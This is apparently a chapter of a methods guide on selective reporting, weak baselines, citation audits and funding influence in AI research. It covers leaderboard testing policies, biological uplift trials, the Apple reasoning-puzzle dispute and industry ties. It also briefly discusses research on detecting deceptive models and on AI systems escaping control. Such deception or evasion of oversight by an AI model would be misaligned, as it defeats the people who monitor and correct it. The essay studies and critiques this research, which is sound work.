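The operators maintain that their testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. In their reply, they promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. LMArena (2025) included that statement in its September policy, along with a public list of retired models. It also began marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in.

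Arena (2026) went further in its April policy. A company that offers a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it. These rules address the problem with Llama 4 and the withdrawal of poor public results.

Companies can still test many unreleased versions, see the scores privately and withdraw any version they like. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public ones. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score and to set a limit, for example three versions at a time. The table above suggests that a limit of three would reduce the inflation from luck without removing it, whereas publishing the number of versions would let readers estimate the inflation.

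### Choosing a weak opponent

Teams usually report a score beside a baseline, and they can choose the baseline too. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles they found that compared the two, 76 reported that machine learning did better and only 4 that it did worse.

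McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to each comparison that favored machine learning. The methods had to be equally accurate or take equal time, because a standard method also runs faster if it's allowed to be less accurate. The standard method also had to be an efficient one for that problem. In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one of these rules. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, and machine learning did worse in seven. In the most cited article, the speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. The ten were mainly well-known articles on simpler problems, so the seven-in-ten share may not hold for the rest.

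McGreivy and Hakim looked for missing results by reading a random sample of abstracts. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. They also compared the abstracts of 76 articles reporting wins over standard methods with those of 60 articles on a technique known to be slower. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts mentioned speed, compared with 8% in the second.

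That contrast overstates the bias, because the review included articles in the first group only if they compared speed somewhere, while the second group was a random sample. The second group is still informative on its own, since only 7 of its 60 articles mentioned anywhere how fast the method was relative to standard ones. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of underreporting but no proof. Their results cover one branch of scientific computing up to April 2023 and can't give an error rate for AI research in general.

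### Release reports for language models

Türkoğlu (2026) examined a similar question for language models in *The novelty exposed*, using a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Twenty-eight of the reports contained a total of 73 claims that some part of the design or training was new. For 19 claims (26%), the developers had compared the model with and without the new part while keeping its size and training data fixed. For another 20, they had made a comparison but changed other things at the same time, and for 34 they gave no comparison.

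Only 4 of the 40 reports stated that the team had done more than one training run. Readers can't tell whether the other 36 teams trained once or many times. Training a large model repeatedly is very expensive, so a single run is often a reasonable choice, but developers could disclose it in one sentence. Developers re-ran the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only 8 reports. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim may still be true, and that one report supplied 9 of the 27 claims from 2025.

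Two AI models read and coded every report. A third settled their disagreements and the claims that only one had found, which came to 33 of the final 73. A program checked that each quotation existed, but not that the model had understood it. The totals are therefore reliable enough to show that controlled tests are uncommon, but too uncertain to rank companies.

Research papers are not much better. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that decide which model, or which part of a model, should handle a request. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied between runs from different random starting points. Without that information, readers usually can't tell whether a one-point gain would appear again in a second run. Mai and colleagues also rated 38% of the comparisons they appraised at high risk of bias,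 rising to 48% for systems that divide work among several AI agents.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

When a company tests whether its model could help with an attack, it may prefer the lowest result. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, and a company runs three trials, each with a standard error of 10 points. The lowest of the three will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Publishing only that trial would make a real danger look negligible, even if everything in its report were true. Some companies may instead prefer a high result, because an alarming result also advertises a powerful model.

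According to the mid-2026 narrative review of biology trials, Meta's model card for Llama 4, the document that describes the model and its testing, mentions an uplift trial with novices but gives no results. This may be a case of an unreported result, but the review misreported the main laboratory trial, so the claim needs checking against the card. Companies also use "uplift testing" loosely. The phrase can refer to a randomised trial or to a set of expert-written questions, and only a trial would have produced success rates for two groups. The review also found no published information about biological testing from DeepSeek, which could mean that the company did no tests or that it kept them private.

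Academic studies fill only part of the gap because they often cover older models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate language models, cites a survey of 11,628 records on the models' use in medicine. The survey found a growing delay between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. A reviewer who relied only on academic papers could therefore underestimate current systems even if researchers published all their results.

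Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. A full account of an uplift trial might reveal which step of making a pathogen most people fail at and which advice got them past it. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which invalidates the test. Companies also protect details of unreleased products, and an outside contractor may have agreed to keep its methods secret.

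These reasons justify withholding protocols, transcripts and questions, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the number of participants, the success rate in each group and the confidence interval. Even a success rate could help an attacker choose a model, which is a fair concern when anyone can download the model but less serious when the company can block dangerous requests. A company could still disclose how many trials it ran, whether it published all of them, and who decided what to publish.

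### When a safety method fails

Selective reporting also affects research on safeguards. If ten teams try a useless method for detecting deceptive models, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to succeed. If only successes are published, readers see a promising paper and none of the failures. They may then trust a safeguard that doesn't work, and other teams may waste months on it.

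METR's second trial of programmers is an example of an evaluation team publishing a failure. METR could have dropped the study or announced only the larger speed-up, but it published both estimates and explained why the design no longer worked. Other researchers can now avoid the same design, and a reviewer can include the estimates with a suitable warning. However, the failure was in a method of measuring AI's effects, and a team whose own safeguard had failed would have more to lose by publishing.

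By contrast, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues went largely as planned, and its organisers published a null main result. Expensive, preregistered studies are more likely to be published whatever they find than a quick test of a monitoring method by two researchers, because many more people are waiting for the results.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that there is a newer reason to publish failures, because language models learn from the scientific literature. A model trained mostly on successes may overestimate how often experiments work, and may judge flawed papers poorly when reviewers use it. This is still a hypothesis. The paper proposes testing it by comparing the share of positive results in several medical fields with the true success rates from trial registries, then checking whether models make worse predictions in fields where the gap is larger.

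### Evidence known to exist but not seen

A reviewer who learns of an unpublished trial should list it with the included studies, mark its result as unavailable and record any request for the numbers. Leaving it out makes the evidence look complete, and counting it as "no effect" assumes a result that nobody outside the company knows.

The reviewer can then calculate how much the missing result could matter. Suppose four published trials of equal size each found an uplift of 10 percentage points, and the reviewer knows of a fifth. If the fifth found no uplift, the average falls to 8 points. If it found 30 points, the average rises to 14. Only a loss of 40 points would reduce the average to zero, which is implausible. The reviewer can then report that AI appears to help, and that the size of the benefit depends partly on a result nobody has released. If only one trial had been published, the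 missing one could overturn the conclusion.

A company's failure to publish a trial can be evidence about the result, if the reviewer has some idea of how often the company publishes good and bad results. Suppose a company publishes nine in ten reassuring results and four in ten alarming ones, and that one trial in five is alarming. Out of 100 trials, 12 alarming and 8 reassuring ones would stay unpublished, so an unpublished trial would have a 60% chance of being alarming, up from 20%. But if the company never publishes such trials, the chance remains 20%. Reviewers rarely know these rates, so they should show how the answer changes under several assumptions.

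Reviewers can sometimes check for unreported results instead of guessing. Anyone with enough money can repeat an uplift trial on a model with public weights, such as Llama 4. For a closed model, a company could let an outside body read the full results in confidence and publish the sample sizes, the differences between groups and a statement that no trials are missing. Readers would have to trust that body, which may depend on the company for future access. Registering each trial before it starts would help more, because outsiders would then know how many results to expect. This is one argument for regulators to ask for a complete list of tests as well as reports on the ones a company selects.

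## Checking whether cited sources support the claim

Unpublished trials are hard to count, but anyone with access to the papers can check a citation. In a citation audit, the auditor takes a published claim, follows every reference behind it and records what each source measured. A systematic reviewer instead starts from a question and looks for all the evidence on it.

Suppose a policy report says that AI helps novices with laboratory work more than the internet does, and gives five references. The auditor first notes that direct evidence would have to come from untrained people doing laboratory work, with a comparison group that had only internet access. The first reference is a news story about the second, which is a review whose evidence on this point comes from the third. The third is an experiment with novices, the fourth gives an expert's opinion, and the fifth reports a model's exam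 scores. The report therefore cites at most one direct test of its claim, and none if the experiment had no internet-only group.

More basic checks are whether the source exists and whether it has been retracted. Leng and Leng report that by 2019 authors had cited a nonexistent paper more than 480 times. Elsevier had invented it as an example reference for a style guide. A real source may also have been retracted, as the ChatGPT meta-analysis was by its journal.

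The auditor then has to decide where a citation trail ends. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about food and about water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and reports how many trails ended in a document that did not contain the claim or that stated it without a source.

A full audit also includes a search for comparable studies that nobody cited. An omission alone proves little, because researchers leave out most of what they could cite. Leng and Leng describe a study by Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman of 1,523 clinical trials, whose reports cited only about a quarter of the relevant earlier trials. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many existed. Omissions become suspicious when most of the omitted studies support the same side of the dispute.

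### A claim about a muscle disease

The best-known model is Greenberg's (2009) *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the muscle disease study mentioned earlier, in which 94% of citations to the early experiments went to the four papers that supported the claim. Greenberg searched PubMed and found 766 papers that might discuss the claim, of which 242 did. He copied out every relevant statement with its references, which gave him 675 citations, and rated 636 as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

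He also read the experiments. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three other laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the rest. A biopsy usually contains thousands of fibres. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had published two papers that weakened the claim. One of the two was never cited in the laboratory's later papers, which cited other original data on the subject 104 times.

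Greenberg gave names to the distortions he found, and they are useful for auditing any subject.

| Distortion | What citing authors do | Example from the muscle-disease papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Papers on animal and cell experiments cited supportive data 31 times and critical data once |
| Amplification | Cite papers that contain no data on the claim | 63% of citation paths ran through one review |
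| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found nothing in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the changes come first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the point | 9 of 37 citations about the order of events |

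He also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while critical paths reached only 28. But path counts rise extremely fast in any connected literature. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, they contain 45 citations and 511 paths back to the first, and an eleventh would bring the paths to 1,023. The citation counts, 636 supportive and 21 critical, show the imbalance better.

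Greenberg tested whether citing habits alone could explain the claim's authority by simulating a network in which papers that made the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities under the same computer method that had identified the supportive ones. He found similar distortions in eight of nine funded grant proposals.

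He studied only one claim, and chose it because he doubted it, so his percentages can't be applied to science in general. Others have since found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread, describes a network in which authors who favoured the operation cited one another heavily, while an article questioning it was cited only twice. The reviewers call those authors "believers", which suggests that they weren't neutral either.

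### The salt dispute

Greenberg traced one claim that most authors accepted. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, studied an open dispute over whether cutting salt across a whole population reduces heart disease, stroke and deaths. They collected 269 reports published between 1978 and 2014 and classified 54% as supporting the claim, 33% as contradicting it and 13% as inconclusive. The reports contained 2,156 citations to one another.

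They then modelled the probability that one report would cite another, allowing for the type of report, its date and the journal's standing. The odds of a citation were 1.51 times as high (1.38 to 1.65) when the two reports had reached the same conclusion. That raises the chance of a citation from the model's baseline of 15% to about 21%.

The study found that both sides prefer to cite reports that agree with them, but the preference is far weaker than the 94% in the muscle-disease papers. If only conclusions affected citation, the study's two probabilities would lead a supportive report to direct about 62% of its citations to other supportive reports, which made up 54% of the total. A contradictory report would direct about 41% of its citations to other contradictory reports, which made up 33%, so it would still mostly cite reports that disagreed with it.

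The results for systematic reviews are more worrying. Ten reviews of salt reduction together included 48 original studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%, and for randomised trials it was 15%. Reviews that favoured salt reduction included 44% of the supportive studies, while other reviews included 23%, and reviews that opposed it similarly favoured opposing studies. This pattern could arise because reviewers chose studies that suited them or because their inclusion rules led them to different conclusions. Some of the variation is legitimate, since the studies covered groups as different as the general public and heart-failure patients, but Trinquart and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

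They classified reports by their conclusions and did not record whether a citation was approving or critical, or rate the quality of the studies. Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, considers this the main weakness. He accepts that the two camps cite differently but argues that a polarised literature does not show real scientific uncertainty, and gives climate change as an example. Neal chairs the Australian division of a group that campaigns for salt reduction, but his argument is sound, because one side could be ignoring bad studies while the other ignores good ones, and the citation counts would not show the difference.

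### The sources behind a policy paper

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some AI models may soon be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) looked up every reference for the biological weapons claim that a reader could find in the paper and asked two questions about each.

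The first test was whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, for example from a search engine or a textbook. The second was whether lack of information is a significant obstacle at all. Knowing how an atomic bomb works doesn't help someone who has no refined uranium, and making a biological weapon may similarly depend on equipment, materials or practice. A model adds to the danger only if it supplies information that is both needed and hard to find.

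1a3orn sorted the sources into three groups. The first, background, included two papers on chemistry agents and a statement from a biosecurity meeting that mostly cited government documents. In one of the chemistry papers, experts had built 17 tools for GPT-4 to use, so the results give little evidence of what the model would contribute by itself.

The second group came from AI companies. Seger and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The only relevant passage 1a3orn found was about compounds already described online, which gives reason to doubt that the model added much. Anthropic's evidence was stronger because the company did address the first test. After experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet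 alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing. It published no data, though, so outsiders could not tell how small the effect was or whether anyone had spent as long searching the web.

The third group consisted of two scientific papers. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is an overview of what models "might" do and leaves open how much better they are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports the only experiment that bore directly on the claim.

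Soice and colleagues ran a class at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without advanced scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain one. There was no comparison group without chatbots, and participants could also use search engines, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots helped. Soice and colleagues also kept no detailed records of the prompts. Their methods section calls the study "a qualitative classroom exercise", but their abstract suggests that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies them. Someone who read only the abstract would expect much stronger evidence than the study provides.

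Seger and colleagues cite the exercise twice, and the Center for AI Safety's overview of AI risks and the statement from the biosecurity meeting cite it too. Several references that look independent therefore rest on the same hour of classroom work. The overview, which 1a3orn also quotes, cites the exercise for a claim that systems like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions. This is what Greenberg calls citation diversion, because Soice and colleagues report that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol.

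After a handful of web searches, 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming information was easy to find online. But someone who has just read the paper knows what to search for, so these searches are no better controlled than the exercise the audit criticises.

### The replies to the audit

The clearest concession concerned a follow-up study from SecureBio, where two of the exercise's authors also worked. 1a3orn had criticised this study too. In it, people with university-level biology questioned the open model Llama 2 and a version with its safeguards removed, and found some but not all of the information they needed. Replying under 1a3orn's post, one of the study's authors agreed that including a group with only internet access would have made it much more rigorous. The team had considered this but decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that current open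 models significantly raise the risk for non-experts.

The same author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model does more than retrieve text because it can answer follow-up questions as a tutor would. The author added that anyone who expects AI to speed up ordinary biology in the next few years should expect it to help with harmful biology as well. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on what people expect of AI in general. The experiment added little support for it, which the author also partly conceded.

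Other commenters pointed out that Seger and colleagues were also writing about future models. This reply partly succeeds. Seger and colleagues write that current models arguably have not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, and they state in a footnote that they make no claim that existing models are too risky. They recommend risk assessments, staged release and government oversight, and say that some models should stay closed "at least initially". 1a3orn had overstated their position by describing it as an argument for banning powerful open models. But 1a3orn also found a passage calling it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose specific extreme risks. Such a near-term forecast needs evidence, such as tests of successive models against the same internet-only group, and none of the cited sources provided that.

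1a3orn treated the paper as representative because four people in AI policy had praised it, but a commenter noticed that all four were its co-authors. One of them replied that their comments had not praised the paper's quality, but thought 1a3orn's criticism of the biological sources was valid. The audit therefore shows what one paper's sources contained, but is weaker evidence about the whole field. It doesn't show selective citation of experiments, because there were almost no controlled experiments to cite in 2023.

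1a3orn went further and suggested that Open Philanthropy, which had funded most of the organisations involved, may have got the science it wanted. Commenters answered that the foundation had also paid for work concluding that AI adds little to biological risk. It had also funded the institute whose researcher 1a3orn cites for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. An employee of one funded organisation could recall the foundation asking it for specific work only once, for a project of case studies on standards.

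These replies weaken the charge that the foundation was buying a conclusion, but they don't rule out a milder bias in its choice of projects. A list of grants can't settle the question, which would take evidence about what the foundation asked for, which proposals it rejected and whether anyone held back unwelcome results. The finding about citations doesn't depend on this, because an experiment without a control group is equally weak whoever pays for it.

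A commenter who worked at SecureBio raised a different defence, that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. People in the field may have been persuaded partly by realistic examples they cannot share. This is a serious point, and it explains why a public list of references may understate what experts know. But it does not explain a missing control group, because researchers and companies can publish success rates without the dangerous details. The commenter also admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong, and outsiders cannot correct the mistake.

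Critics of the policy papers have overstated evidence too. AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* rightly faults an MIT study for making no comparison with the internet. It then counters that study with the later RAND and OpenAI trials, in which chatbot users did not do significantly better. As described earlier, those trials were too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

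### When sceptics do the citing

People who doubt AI's abilities can put just as much weight on a single source. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, and many readers took it as proof that language models cannot reason. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the technology, titled his post about it "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

The Apple team tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models included versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek with and without this extra working, and a program checked every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better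 on moderately hard ones, and both failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

One objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the full answer takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. On that estimate, no model could have listed the moves for 13 or more discs, so failures there are uninformative. But the models were already failing at around ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens.

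A small, constant error rate can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse. If a model got each move right 99.5% of the time and one mistake counted as failure, it would solve five discs (31 moves) 86% of the time, eight discs (255 moves) 28% of the time, and ten discs (1,023 moves) less than 1% of the time.

A second objection is decisive for some versions of the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team counted the models' failures on those versions. The objection doesn't affect the failures on smaller puzzles, including one with three pairs that takes only 11 moves.

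Alex Lawsen made both objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed an AI model as co-author. He also showed that models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 discs. That shows they know the method, which appears in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out step by step. Lawsen later said the piece began as a joke and contained mistakes, so it is a poor source for dismissing the Apple paper.

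The partial replication in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is more useful. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let a model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes most of the pressure on output length, but the model still struggled at around eight discs. It succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi result therefore largely held up, but the river-crossing result did not.

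The Apple paper supports only the claim that several models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long sequences of moves in text. It does not show that models cannot reason, and its authors acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. It also provides no evidence about models released since.

An audit like Greenberg's would be needed to establish how often later authors mention the objections. The auditor would record what each citing paper claims, whether it mentions the length limit and the unsolvable puzzles, and when it appeared, since nobody writing in the first days could have known about the replies. The audit would also need to cover papers that cite only Lawsen, because they leave out the failures his objections don't explain.

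### What an audit leaves open

An audit can establish how many independent tests a claim rests on, whether the sources say what people cite them for, and whether authors have ignored one side, but it cannot recover unpublished studies. Ioannidis (2016), in *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, points out that the published literature is the product of many earlier choices about what to study, analyse and publish. A claim can therefore be false even if every citation behind it is accurate.

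A claim can also be true when its cited sources don't support it. Greenberg did no experiments on muscle tissue and did not try to settle whether the claim was true. The biological-risk papers of 2023 were not based on controlled experiments. Later trials found that novices with AI did far better on computer-based biology problems, while the laboratory result was inconclusive. The trials support part of what the policy writers feared, although their own references did not.

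## Divided research communities, funding and policy advocacy

An audit can show that writers on one side of a dispute keep citing the same few papers, but it rarely shows why. One innocent explanation is that people who share a concern also work together, apply to the same funders and read each other's drafts. Two such communities study the harms of AI. AI safety researchers mostly study how advanced systems might deceive their users or escape control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as biased decisions. Some ethics researchers complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms, and some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

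### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which reduced the set to 6,442. Going by the search terms, 2,874 of these were about safety alone, 2,959 about ethics alone and 609 about both.

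Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship rather than citations, because a joint paper is direct evidence of collaboration, while a citation may be praise, criticism or courtesy. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between members of the same group. If the groups were of similar size, random pairing would put about half of the ties within the same group.

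The method itself produces some of that gap, because the papers that connect two authors also determine their labels. Two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Someone with only safety papers can't have written with someone with only ethics papers, since the joint paper would count in both records. Every tie between the groups must therefore involve at least one of the 2,328 authors with mixed records, each of whom the calculation apparently assigned to one group. A fairer test would label authors by their earlier papers and then look at whom they wrote with next.

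The most connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the link between the two groups depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the group labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

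The distances are also smaller than the word "schism" in the abstract suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, which is lower than the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels but higher than the 15.0% for pairs within ethics.

Safety and ethics researchers can read each other's papers carefully and cite them fairly without ever writing one together. Testing for selective citation would mean repeating the analysis done for the salt dispute, to check whether authors prefer studies that agree with them among those on the same question. But safety and ethics researchers often study different questions.

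### What companies study

Researchers' choice of questions may depend on who employs them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an AI model to help classify 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability.

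Company researchers increasingly concentrated on pre-release questions, such as how to align a model with its developers' intentions and how to test it. Universities did most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight topics that matter once people are using a system, including medicine, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Both groups neglected these topics to a similar degree, with 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covering them. Accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, made up about twice as large a share of company papers (24 of 1,527) as of university papers (28 of 3,578). These counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions.

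The classification is rough. The search for the eight topics would miss a paper that described a risk in other words. The team asked two AI models how much of the testing research concerned released systems, but the models left many papers unclassified, and one put most of those in the pre-release category only "when pushed". The separate totals for companies and universities add up to 8,261 papers, not 9,439.

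Published papers are also an incomplete guide to what a company studies, as the unreported tests described earlier show. The team's recommendation that outside researchers get access to records of how released systems behave is reasonable even if a company understands its product's failures very well, because nobody else can check this.

### How often people cite industry-funded papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compares 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funding their authors acknowledged.

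| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians are the safest numbers to use. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% in the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this division inflates the smallest group's percentage. Gnewuch and Ruas also write that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation, which has to be squared to give the share explained, about 1.8%.

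Industry-funded papers cited one another only about 2 points more than average, and the other two groups favoured their own papers more strongly, despite the "greater insularity" in the paper's full title. A citation also does not always mean that the citing researcher accepted a conclusion. Thousands of researchers cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning software, because they used the software. The advantage is also uneven across companies, and according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), it shrinks but remains when the three most productive companies are left out.

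### The figures in "Smokescreen"

Hiscott (2025) argues in *Smokescreen* that companies have captured AI research and that waiting for proof of harm is therefore a mistake. The essay gives four striking figures, all from real studies that measured something narrower than the essay implies.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that papers by industry authors were "around 73 percent more likely to be highly cited" than papers by academic teams. The figure is for papers published in 2015, with citations counted up to 2020, and "highly cited" meant being among the 10% most cited AI papers of the year. The gap narrowed when they adjusted for team size, the authors' standing, field and year. When they used natural logarithms, industry teams had about 30% more citations than university teams before the adjustment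 and about 20% more after it.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty in computer science at four prestigious universities had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. A company award, graduate fellowship or internship at any point in a career counted. The "ethics faculty" were computer scientists with at least one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015.

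The percentages exclude professors whose history was unclear. Of 49 professors with an ethics paper, 32 had a tie, one had none and 16 were unknown, so the true share is between 65% and 98%. Among AI faculty, 75 had a tie, 10 had none and 50 were unknown, so the range is 56% to 93%. The 88% figure for AI faculty is also hard to check, because the four universities' figures in the underlying table add up to 61 professors with ties, not 75. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to those in the ethics table, which is probably a copying error. Among all computer science professors with a known history, 84% had a tie, so those who wrote about ethics were not very unusual.

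*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that only two of 100 prominent papers mentioned any negative potential of AI, and only one of those discussed it. The papers date from 2008–09 and 2018–19. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the wider impact of their work, so the result is weak evidence about papers written since.

Even with these corrections, the figures show that industry ties are common at leading universities and that industry papers draw more attention. But none of the four shows that company money changed a result.

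### Ties that papers don't mention

The journals' own disclosure rules give a better measure of industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at these companies, and collaboration with their staff, but only within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. Of the 295 articles, 49% had a tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

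The true share of articles with industry ties is probably higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded them. Articles with ties also received about twice as much attention, and they were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. This difference could mean that companies prefer studies of users to studies of their own products, or, more innocently, that they collaborate with people who already study topics they find useful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

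Disclosure alone would not let outsiders check the results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that journals routinely waive the requirement for ethics-board approval when companies do the research, so companies can publish experiments that independent scientists could not ethically repeat.

### Donors who worry about AI

Philanthropists have commitments too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to AI safety research. In an appeal to other donors, it says that it and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of its money, provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and suggests that others could correct its blind spots.

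Many of the funding totals in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its AI safety donations in 2026. The bulletin's compiler was somewhat surprised that all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to AI, 86% of its total, though the analyst classified the 89 recipients by reading their websites.

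Several of these donors support the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a safety research group, lists both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters. Two research groups that look independent may therefore rely on the same few donors.

Donors influence research mostly by choosing which questions to fund. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked for proposals to prepare for the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". Someone who considers that risk negligible is unlikely to apply. The topic is a legitimate choice, but readers will find many resulting studies on how models might deceive people and few on whether the worry is misplaced.

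This doesn't show that the answers are biased. If someone counted any support at any time, as Abdalla and Abdalla did, nearly every researcher at a donor-funded safety group would have a financial tie, and the percentage would not measure the quality of their work. A better test is to compare studies of the same question that have different funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence from other industries that company-linked studies tend to report the results companies prefer. Neither the industry figures nor the philanthropic figures above come from such a comparison for AI.

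### Should rules wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and called for policy "rooted in science and fact". Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring such evidence before regulating can make it harder to get.

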